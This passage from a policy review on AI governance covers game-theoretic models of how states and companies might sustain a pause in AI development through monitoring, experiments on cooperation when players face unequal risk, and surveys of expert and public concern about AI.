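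Gan models the temptation to cheat by assigning each state 2.5 points if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other state resumes development and both end up racing. A 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough to make a state comply, because it lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as if both pause.

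Catching cheats within a short window takes more monitoring than catching them within a long one, and monitoring costs money. Neither state will pay more than it gains from the agreement, which is 1.5 points. Let *C*, *B* and *R* be the payoffs from cooperating, breaking out successfully and racing, let *w* be the window in months, and let *k* be the price of one unit of monitoring. When the two states have the same payoffs, cooperation can last if

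ln[(*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*k*.

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter a breach, and the right side is the most either state will buy. With *k* at 27, the window must be at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Price of enough monitoring, against a gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
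| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Cooperation can hold until month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the price prevents an agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation can hold only until month 10.9. Gan also tried a treaty that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both states, so they will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

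These figures in months are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guided the values for survival and strategic control, and that the price of monitoring is also illustrative. Whatever these values are, a pause gets harder to police if computing capacity keeps growing and nothing else changes. Racing remains a possible outcome even where an agreement holds, so the condition shows that cooperation can last, not that states will choose it.

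An agreement that satisfies both signatories could also look weak to countries outside it. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a state that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Even if the two states bought as much monitoring as they would ever be willing to pay for, a breach by the follower on the first day would still succeed about half the time, according to Gan's formula. An exposed country outside the agreement might reasonably want better odds, and might have to help pay for the extra monitoring.

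### Unequal exposure in a two-state pause

Gan's main example gives both states the same exposure. In a catastrophe, each loses 1 point for survival, plus whatever strategic control it had. The equations allow different values, and the table below uses some. Only the baseline date of 18.9 comes from the paper. The other dates are calculations from Gan's formulas and published catch-up times.

| Survival at stake for the leader | Survival at stake for the follower | Cooperation can last until |
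|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Month 18.9 |
| 1 | 2 | About month 27 |
| 1 | 0 | About month 2 |
| 0 | 1 | About month 12 |
| 4 | 1 | No agreement |

A follower with more to lose from AI risks helps the agreement because it has less reason to cheat, but one with nothing at stake except control almost destroys it. Such a follower gains less from the pause, so it will pay for less monitoring, yet it needs more monitoring to keep it from cheating. When the leader is the one with only control at stake, the damage is smaller and comes mainly from its reluctance to pay for monitoring.

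In the last row, a leader with 4 points of survival at stake is so afraid of a race that it would rather wait than restart, even if it caught the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection can deter it. Exposure to AI risk therefore makes a state want an agreement but can also leave it unable to enforce one.

Gan found the same problem after replacing the game's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first the leader wouldn't dare to restart. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough that the leader's threat to restart is believable, and cooperation can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Until then, states in that position would need another penalty for cheating, such as losing trade or access to chips.

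The agreement also ends sooner if the countries have unequal prospects in a race. Gan's main example assumes that each country would end up with half the strategic control if both raced. If the leader would instead get 55%, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8, and at 60%, only until month 2.9. The follower expects a smaller share, so it gains less from preserving the current balance and more from upsetting it.

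Equality also makes cooperation difficult. A follower that relies only on its own research catches up in 6.0 months, less than the 6.9 months that cooperation needs. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two countries have the same capability, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement between them depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, cooperation can't begin. Cheaper monitoring could change this, since at half the price a window of 3.45 months would be long enough.

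Much also depends on what counts as a successful breach. Gan treats a leader as beaten once the follower passes its frozen models. But in the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone matters, a breach by the follower would not be decisive. The 18.9 months matter if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because whoever holds it could use it to attack.

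### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 when AI is roughly as capable as top human experts, and resume in 2040. As Gan describes it, each country would declare its computing capacity, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, training would take place only in audited facilities, and research would be open.

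A five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Even with cheap monitoring, cooperation wouldn't last five years. The figure of 31.8 months is a little too low for this comparison, because it assumes a planned pause of 36 months, and a party that cheats near the end of that pause runs out of time. Extending Gan's catch-up figures suggests that a longer pause with half-price monitoring might hold for about three years.

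The comparison is rough because Gan's example starts at an earlier stage of AI development than Plan A's pause, and because by 2035 China could trail the United States by much less than the six months Gan assumes, which would make matters worse. But the window shrinks in Gan's equations only because computing capacity grows, so a treaty that also froze the number of AI chips would keep it from shrinking. This may be the most valuable term that Plan A could add or strengthen. Gan suggests two other remedies, an earlier restart and a detection standard that becomes stricter each year.

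In the simulations, a mutual pause greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. Under that assumption, the risk is 80% in a race between the two countries, 27% with a 12-month mutual pause and 7% with a 24-month mutual pause. If the other country carries on and remains dangerous, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%. Help with safety might then be more useful than a longer pause for a follower with poor safety practices.

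Restraint by the leader alone gives mixed results. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers the risk to 29%, nearly as far as a mutual pause does. But a ceiling on monthly risk, which would lower the danger from the leader's own models, raises global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader near the end, when the models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up with its own models.

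### A limit on the chance of winning by cheating

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study the same problem with far fewer numbers. The guarantees are devices built into AI chips that could prove how someone has used the chips or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie ask how good such a system would have to be for two rival powers to keep an agreement.

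They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. If one state cheats, the agreement collapses and a race follows. Winning the race is worth *V*, while losing it is worth 0 and so is a catastrophe. Let *d* be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the probability that the state that cheated first wins if it doesn't. Cheating is then worth *V*(1 − *d*)*p*, and a state has no reason to cheat if

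*V*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1, or *p* < 1/[*V*(1 − *d*)].

Aarne and Petrie suggest that *V* might be at most 1.5 and *d* at least 10%. The limit is then 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so a state would need almost a three-in-four chance of winning before cheating made sense. They think chip-based monitoring could detect cheating quickly enough to make such odds unlikely.

This limit is sensitive to *V*, as they acknowledge, and falls to 0.56 if winning is worth twice as much as cooperating. Their paper also mistakenly gives 1/*V* as the risk of catastrophe above which nobody would ever cheat, but the inequality puts it at 1 − 1/*V*. The correct threshold is more favorable to an agreement than they claim when *V* is 1.5 (33% instead of 67%), but much less favorable when *V* is 5 (80% instead of 20%).

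In the paper, both states have the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If one government instead puts the risk at 5% and the other at 30%, with *V* still at 1.5, the first complies only if its chance of winning is below 0.70, while the second complies unless its chance exceeds 0.95. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Inspections therefore have to be good enough to keep the less worried government in compliance, even if the other would comply under much weaker checks.

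A government's chance of winning also depends on its starting position. Aarne and Petrie use the same inequality to ask whether a leader would join an agreement. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe at 17% or more, whereas a follower with a 55% chance would join whatever it thought of the risk. In the Roussel model, by contrast, it was the follower that had to fear the risk.

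The two models assume different agreements. During a pause in the Roussel model, the leader keeps its advantage and will probably still win later, so it gives up little, while the follower gives up its only chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie imagine a fairly equal settlement in which the leader gives up its chance of dominance. Negotiators could therefore choose, to some extent, which party they need to persuade, because the leader would more easily accept an agreement that preserves its position, and the follower one that shares power or benefits.

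Aarne and Petrie mention that a follower could offer concessions to a reluctant leader. In the example, a leader that has an 80% chance of winning and estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe values the race at 1.14, so concessions would have to make the agreement at least 14% more valuable to it. These concessions would be a side payment to the stronger party, and all the objections to such payments apply.

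The model implausibly assumes that defeat by a rival is exactly as bad as nuclear war or human disempowerment by AI. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer defeat. They expect that correcting this assumption would make cheating somewhat more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. The correction would also allow states' exposure to differ more, since a well-defended state could lose less than its rival in a limited catastrophe.

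A follower might also fear the leader's success more than its failure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and a rival that might attack to prevent it. The leading state tries to show beforehand that it would not use its advantage against the rival's sovereignty. Its gain from doing so anyway depends partly on the signal it sent, so a government that had visibly constrained itself might gain less. Inspections that only check for dangerous AI would do little to reduce this fear.

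### Companies that share a hazard

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied companies instead of states, and asked when two profit-maximising rivals would slow down without a government telling them to. Each company can change its speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both companies risk a disaster whenever the more capable of their AI models is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

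At low risk the companies race. At high risk they pace themselves, staying close to what safety research can handle, and in between either can happen. A simple comparison shows where restraint starts to pay for two companies that are level with each other. Suppose that their profits grow by 4% a year if both go at full speed and by 2% if they keep to the pace of safety research. Racing adds 2% growth, so pacing is at least as profitable if racing carries an effective risk of disaster of 2% a year or more. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

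In this model, when one company is ahead, it advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing throughout. This looks like Subversion but is much less dangerous, because the model assumes that only the most capable AI creates risk. That assumption would fail if a follower's weaker AI could still help someone release a pathogen.

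Exposure differs slightly here, since the more successful company has more profit to lose. But the companies lose only profit in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that the companies would find it easier to hold back if they also bore some of society's losses, which liability laws could make them do.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race among three American companies. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

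The companies go too fast because each counts only its own share of the harm its haste does to all three, and because each wants to win the commercial prize. By Gan's measure, a racing company would accept another month's delay only if it reduced the accumulated risk by 8.3 percentage points, whereas 0.25 points would be enough under the common rule. If one company alone slowed to the common pace, the others would slow only a little. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule achieves. In the same model, the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own speed.

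Gan's case for a common rule is fairly robust, but the explanation for the race is less so. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then adjusted the strength of the commercial contest until the companies chose to put half their computing capacity into research, so the contest unsurprisingly explains much of their haste. On average, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but this falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. In that milder case, the common rule still lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%. The model leaves out everyone who isn't a shareholder, and counting the public's losses would strengthen the case for slowing down.

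### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to use a dangerous military technology, where a disaster affects all states. In their model, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but compete harder and cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

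Fudenberg and Koh found a clearer benefit from openness. If a company can develop a model privately and reveal it after a delay, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy is similarly harmful in Gan's treaty model, where the treaty depends on finding a breach in time.

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Before an agreement, learning that a rival is only weeks behind could prompt the leader to speed up development. Under an agreement, each side needs to know whether the other is complying, which depends more on inspecting chips and training records than on knowing everything the rival's best model can do. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since an inspector who sees enough to rule out a secret training run may also learn things of military value. Gan's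 model counts only the resources that monitoring uses and omits this security risk. A government that worried about the risk would accept less inspection than the model predicts, and the agreement would end sooner.

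## Experiments on cooperation under unequal risk

People often depart from the assumption in coalition and race models that each party works out what is best for itself and then does it. Economists and psychologists have run experiments in which volunteers must pay, usually with real money, to avert a shared loss. A few of these experiments expose some players to more risk than others. A recent experiment puts pairs of players in a race to develop AI.

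### The collective-risk game

Most of these experiments build on a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to imitate climate change. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays a non-refundable €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then sees what the others paid. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, all six keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, which they know from the start.

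An equal share of the target is €2 a round, which leaves each player with €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. At the highest risk, a successful group therefore ends up five times as well off, on average, as a group that does nothing. But Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues report in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) that only about half the groups succeeded at that risk. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups in the experiment missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst way to fail because the players have already paid and may still lose the rest of their money.

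Free-riding only partly explains why groups fail. In the coalition models, a little less effort always means a little less safety. In these experiments, the last €4 can prevent the whole loss, so a player who expects the group to come close to its target has good reason to pay. Groups also fail because their members doubt one another or can't agree on how much each should pay.

Vicens and colleagues repeated the game at a 90% risk with 324 visitors to a public fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73, and promised to spend the fund on planting trees. Every group reached the target, and most of them paid early. With the same rules and risk, success rates were therefore about 50% in one place and 100% in another. A success rate from one experiment is weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere, so the useful comparisons are between groups in the same experiment.

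### Unequal wealth and non-binding promises

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran the game at a 50% risk with 240 students in Germany. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €6 from each player. In the other half it took €12 from three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor had €28 left when the real choices began and the rich still had €40. Some groups could also make two non-binding announcements during the game of how much they planned to pay.

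| | Equal wealth | Unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| **No announcements** | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| **Announcements** | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These numbers are so small that a gap at least as large as the one between five groups and two would appear by chance about a third of the time even if inequality had no effect. The players' choices within the games are better evidence that inequality mattered. A poor player who paid €2 a round from the fourth round on would end up with €14, the same amount that player could expect after paying nothing. So the poor had a financial reason to cooperate only if the rich paid more than the poor did.

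In successful unequal groups, the rich paid more, until rich and poor players had each given about €20 over the whole game. In failing groups, the rich gave €12.83 each and the poor €18.17. The rich also had to act early. They paid an average of €3.17 in the fourth round in groups that succeeded, and €2.06 in groups that failed. After the game, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more in the rounds they controlled.

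Players mostly kept their promises. Unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 for the last three rounds and paid €31.80. In another experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped even culturally mixed groups but did not change the behaviour of committed free-riders. An AI declaration without penalties might likewise help governments that already want to cooperate, but not change the behaviour of those that resist.

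A group can also succeed while sharing the burden very unevenly. In about half of the Barcelona games, players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorest gave 71% of their money and the richest gave 47%.

### Unequal risk between equally rich players

The cleanest test of unequal risk is a 2022 experiment by Reindl, which gave every group the same total wealth and the same total possible loss. Groups of four had to contribute 80 tokens to avoid a loss. If an equal group failed, each member lost 30 tokens. If an unequal group failed, two members lost 40 each and the other two lost 20 each. According to the summary in *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2025), both kinds of group succeeded equally often, and the more exposed players contributed more. Reindl nonetheless thought that the groups with unequal risk had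 a harder time, because their members disagreed more about what was fair.

Waichman, Requate and colleagues found in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* that groups whose members stood to lose different amounts avoided the catastrophe more often than groups whose members stood to lose the same amount.

Bargaining gives a less hopeful result. *Collective Risk and Distributional Equity in Climate Change Bargaining* (Mahajan, Kline and Tingley, 2021) reports an experiment in which 182 American students bargained in pairs over how to split a bill of 100 points. One player proposed a split and the other accepted or refused. After each refusal, the talks had a one-in-four chance of ending, in which case each player might lose everything. If the talks continued, the other player made a counter-offer, with a higher risk of loss if that failed too. The acceptance rates below follow from the paper's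 regression results.

| Type of pair | Wealth | Risk of loss if talks end after one refusal | First offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 and 100 | 20% and 20% | 26% |
| Unequal wealth | 150 and 50 | 20% and 20% | 31% |
| Unequal risk | 100 and 100 | 5% and 20% | 15% |
| Unequal wealth and risk | 150 and 50 | 5% and 20% | 24% |

Unequal risk on its own led to the least agreement. Mahajan and colleagues don't blame the safer players, who offered to pay more than theory predicted. The exposed players often refused these offers and replied with low ones, perhaps because they didn't want anyone to exploit their weakness. But the theory predicts that a safer player will pay at most 17 of the 100 points in the first round, compared with 42 when both players are equally at risk. A safer player could offer more than that and still leave the exposed player to pay most of the total, so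 some refusals may have been reasonable protests.

The experiment also made risk unequal by lowering one player's risk and leaving the other's unchanged. The unequal pairs were therefore in less danger overall, which could have made them less eager to settle even if inequality had no effect. Reindl, whose design avoids this problem, found no difference in success. Together, the three studies give little reason to think that unequal exposure alone makes cooperation impossible.

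### Whether the exposed are to blame

In Reindl's game, players did nothing to earn their level of risk. Malthouse and colleagues tested whether it matters how people come to be exposed. They put 164 people into groups of four and gave each person £10 and each group a target of £24. If a group missed the target, two of its members had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money and the other two had a 90% chance. A lottery assigned the lower risk in some groups, while in others it went to the two best scorers in an arithmetic test.

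Sixteen of the 21 lottery groups reached the target (76%), but only eight of the 20 test groups did (40%). Both safer and more exposed players paid more when luck decided their risk, especially in the early rounds. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), by the same team, found no such effect for unequal wealth. Rich players paid about as much whether they had earned their wealth or won it. The team suggests that people are used to feeling responsible for their wealth but not for their exposure to a shared danger.

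Paying an equal share of the target, £6, made no financial sense for a safer player, because it left £4, while paying nothing and letting the group fail left £5 on average. Yet only three of the 82 safer players paid nothing. The safer players paid £5.18 on average and the exposed players £5.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Because no group had equal risks, the experiment cannot show whether inequality itself helped or hurt cooperation.

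A state's exposure to AI risk depends partly on luck and partly on its own choices. A small country did not choose where frontier developers would set up, but its government may have neglected its hospitals' computers. A well-defended state could argue that it paid for its own safety and owes nothing to states that didn't. If the experiment's result also holds for states, exposed states would benefit from stressing the causes they could not control.

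Players' views of fairness also suited their own interests. Before the game, they correctly answered that contributions had to average £6 to raise the £24 needed. They then judged, on average, that safer players should pay £5.67 and exposed players £5.15, which would have raised less than £22. Players also tended to think that people in their own position should pay less than the others.

### When the poor are also more exposed

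In a 2013 experiment, Burton-Chellew, May and West varied wealth and risk in four combinations, and cooperation collapsed when the poorer players faced the greater risk. The rich then had less to fear and gave a smaller share of their money. This seems to suggest that unequal risk harms cooperation only when the poor bear more of it, but Vicens and colleagues report that some rich players were reluctant to pay even when they were at greater risk themselves.

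Reindl found the opposite. In one version of that game, two players were rich and stood to lose 20 tokens, while two were poor and stood to lose 40. These groups were the most successful. The rich paid more than half the total, which averaged more than 20 tokens each to avoid a loss of 20. In the bargaining experiment, pairs with unequal risk also agreed more readily when their wealth was unequal, accepting 24% of first offers, compared with 15% when their wealth was equal.

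The design of the games probably explains some of the conflict between the results. Burton-Chellew and colleagues changed more than one thing at a time, so their results cannot isolate the effect of unequal risk. They also followed the original game, in which each payment leaves a player with less to lose and less reason to keep paying. Reindl instead fixed the loss in advance. Reindl also let players announce their plans twice, which had helped the unequal groups in the study by Tavoni and colleagues.

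Reindl offers another explanation. When only risk differs, some players think those who benefit most should pay most, while others prefer equal shares. When the exposed players are also poor, it is much clearer that the rich should pay extra. If the same were true of AI, a leading power might have more arguments over payment with its wealthy but exposed allies than with poor states.

Players' exposure to risk is not enough to predict who will pay more. In Reindl's game, the more exposed players paid more when everyone was equally rich, but the safer players paid more when the exposed players were also poor. In the game with the lottery and the arithmetic test, exposed players paid hardly any more than the others.

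### How much inequality a group can stand

The experiments with volunteers compare only one or two levels of inequality. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulation to test many more. In the simulation, 200 software agents repeatedly play in random groups of six. Each agent contributes a tenth of its wealth or nothing, and a group succeeds if at least three members contribute. If the group fails, each member may suffer a disaster that takes 70% of its remaining wealth. Agents become more likely to repeat choices that turned out well for them.

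The parameter *δ* (delta) measures how unequal the risks are. Half the agents face a risk of *r* + *δ* and the other half a risk of *r* − *δ*, where *r* is the average risk. For example, if *r* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.2, the two risks are 0.7 and 0.3.

As inequality in risk (*δ*) rose, fewer groups reached the target. High-risk agents contributed more often, but not enough to offset the larger cutback by low-risk agents. Success fell most steeply when *δ* reached 0.5, so that half the agents carried all the risk and the rest carried none. When *δ* was only 0.1, inequality made little or no difference if the average risk was 30% or more, but it reduced success if the average risk was 10%.

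The payoffs may explain these results. An agent whose own risk is above about 9% does better if everyone contributes than if nobody does. In both cases where inequality clearly did damage, half the agents faced no risk and so had nothing to gain from success. The exposed agents could not replace them, because about a third of randomly drawn groups contain fewer than three exposed members. A state that faces less risk than others may still have enough at stake to cooperate, but one that faces no risk needs some other benefit in return.

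Merhej and colleagues point out that the agents would behave the same way if their real risks were equal and only their beliefs about the risk differed. But better information could bring mistaken beliefs closer together, while a real difference in exposure would call for altruism or some kind of contract. The simulation did not let agents talk to or pay each other, so it probably understates how well unequal groups can cooperate.

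### Falling behind in an AI race

Players in the collective-risk game can refuse to reduce the danger but cannot add to it, whereas parties in a race can gain by taking risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online who played in pairs as rival companies.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but the players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they were tied.

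A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a company that chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Both players in a pair had the same maximum.

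Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would behave more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that a separate test of players' appetite for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% treatment later.

The rules may explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, a company that also plays safe ties and earns 59 points. If it chooses unsafe development once, it wins, and its risk of a setback is only 10% even with a 90% maximum, so it can expect about 99 points. With a 60% maximum it can expect about 103, so the incentive to choose unsafe development once is almost the same.

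The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory search for patterns after the researchers' predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the rival made the odds of an unsafe reply about 1.8 times as high.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice fell slightly with each extra step behind. The researchers warn that these associations may not be causal.

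The experiment also leaves out unequal exposure. A player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, so no careful player could suffer from a rival's accident, as Hugging Face did. Even so, if governments copied one another as the players did, one visible breach of an agreement could provoke others, and visible compliance could encourage more compliance.

### Volunteers and governments

The difference between students and officials may matter less than it seems. Mahajan and colleagues cite research in which students sometimes behaved, on average, much as elites did, and in which politicians had many of the same biases as the public. A more important difference is that officials represent other people. In a 2015 experiment by Brick and Visser, participants represented their own countries. Groups failed more often when the players knew how rich and how vulnerable each country was than when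 they had to choose without knowing which position they would occupy.

Generosity also cost players little in these games. A safer player in Reindl's unequal groups stood to lose €5, and the people who played for £10 in the lottery and arithmetic groups went home with £5.64 on average. A leading power that slowed its developers could give up billions and part of its military lead. The safer players' willingness to pay more than self-interest required is therefore the finding least likely to carry over to AI. Self-serving ideas of fairness are more likely to carry over, since they appeared even when the sums were tiny, and Tavoni and colleagues note that other researchers have found them in climate negotiations.

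The collective-risk game is also simpler than the problem governments face. Every player knows that €120 will be enough and can see what the others have paid. Nobody knows how much restraint would prevent loss of control, and a developer could hide a training run. As Tavoni and colleagues explain, a known target makes enforcement easier because falling short of it means disaster. If no such target exists, or nobody knows where it is, each government can tell itself that doing a little less won't matter.

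Governments have tools that the players lacked. They can pay a reluctant partner, send inspectors or restrict trade, and they will have to deal with one another for decades. The failure of six strangers to raise €120 therefore doesn't show that states would fail too.

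## Surveys of who thinks AI is dangerous

In the experiments, the researchers told players their chance of a loss. Governments have to judge for themselves how dangerous AI is, and in the race models an agreement can fail because one government is not worried enough. Surveys of experts and the public are one source of evidence about such beliefs.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

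For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that both take cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks that experts rated most severe and for misalignment, the category closest to loss of control.

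| Risk | Current practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The danger from competition falls by more than half if everyone takes precautions, as the second column assumes. But each party in a race has a reason not to take them, so getting everyone to do so is much of what an agreement would have to achieve.

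"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A few very expensive cyberattacks could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. The figure for misalignment is close to the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for a race to superintelligence, but this gives their assumption little support, because few governments would choose to lose such a race to avoid $100 billion in damage.

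The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that worried experts may have been more willing to take part, and that specialists tend to assign higher odds to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Because 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, the averages mostly reflect opinion there.

The experts also rated seven kinds of actor on their vulnerability to AI risks and their responsibility for addressing them. They considered AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave the affected public little responsibility. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts rated companies that supply computing power or data as the least vulnerable.

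Developers fell in between, rated moderately to highly vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues attribute this rating, which may seem high for a likely dragger, to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. Developers' vulnerability therefore depends partly on government policy, and a government that shields its developers from liability also gives them less reason to be careful.

The study found that information, finance and national security were the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. A leading power has a great deal at stake in all three, which is some evidence against the idea that its defences will keep it safe. But the study did not compare countries.

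Experts agreed more often on extreme ratings than on moderate ones. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the typical answer was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Each expert also listed the three risks that concerned them most, and no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. They differed sharply on how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

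Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about vulnerability are mostly factual and those about responsibility are mostly moral. If governments disagree in the same way, joint research could help them settle who is vulnerable, but they would still have to bargain over who should pay.

### Public concern in different countries

Opinion polls reach many more countries, but their results depend heavily on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, by varying amounts. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer, that they were equally concerned and excited.

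The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that in 2025 an average of 52% of people across 30 countries said AI products excited them and 53% said AI made them nervous, so some people must have said both. Pew makes people choose which feeling is stronger, so its results don't show the excitement of people who are more worried than excited.

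Four recent international polls nevertheless find a similar pattern. They are reported in Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026, on a Gallup poll), and GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* (on a survey by the British firm Public First).

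| Poll | Question | Most worried | Least worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 36 countries | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | High-income countries (median of 40% more concerned) | Middle-income countries (31%) |
| Ipsos, 32 countries | Do AI products make you nervous or excited? | Europe and North America | Asia and Latin America |
| Gallup, 37 countries | Will AI help or harm people in your country, and improve or worsen your life? | United States, Egypt and Palestine, where pessimism prevailed | China (93% positive) and Vietnam (91%) |
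| Public First, 15 countries | Will AI make society better or worse? | United States and Canada | Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil |

European opinion varies. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that about half of Italians and Greeks were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. Ireland, Malta and the Netherlands are the only European Union countries in Gallup's "worried West". *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) reports that India was near the low extreme in Pew's 2025 survey, with 19% more concerned than excited.

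The evidence on China is thin, since neither Pew's nor Public First's 2026 poll included it. Gallup asked about everyday benefits, but someone who expects AI to improve their life may still fear that people will lose control of it. Gallup ran its poll with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, also warn that a question that is easy to understand in one country could confuse people in another.

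### Whether concern follows exposure

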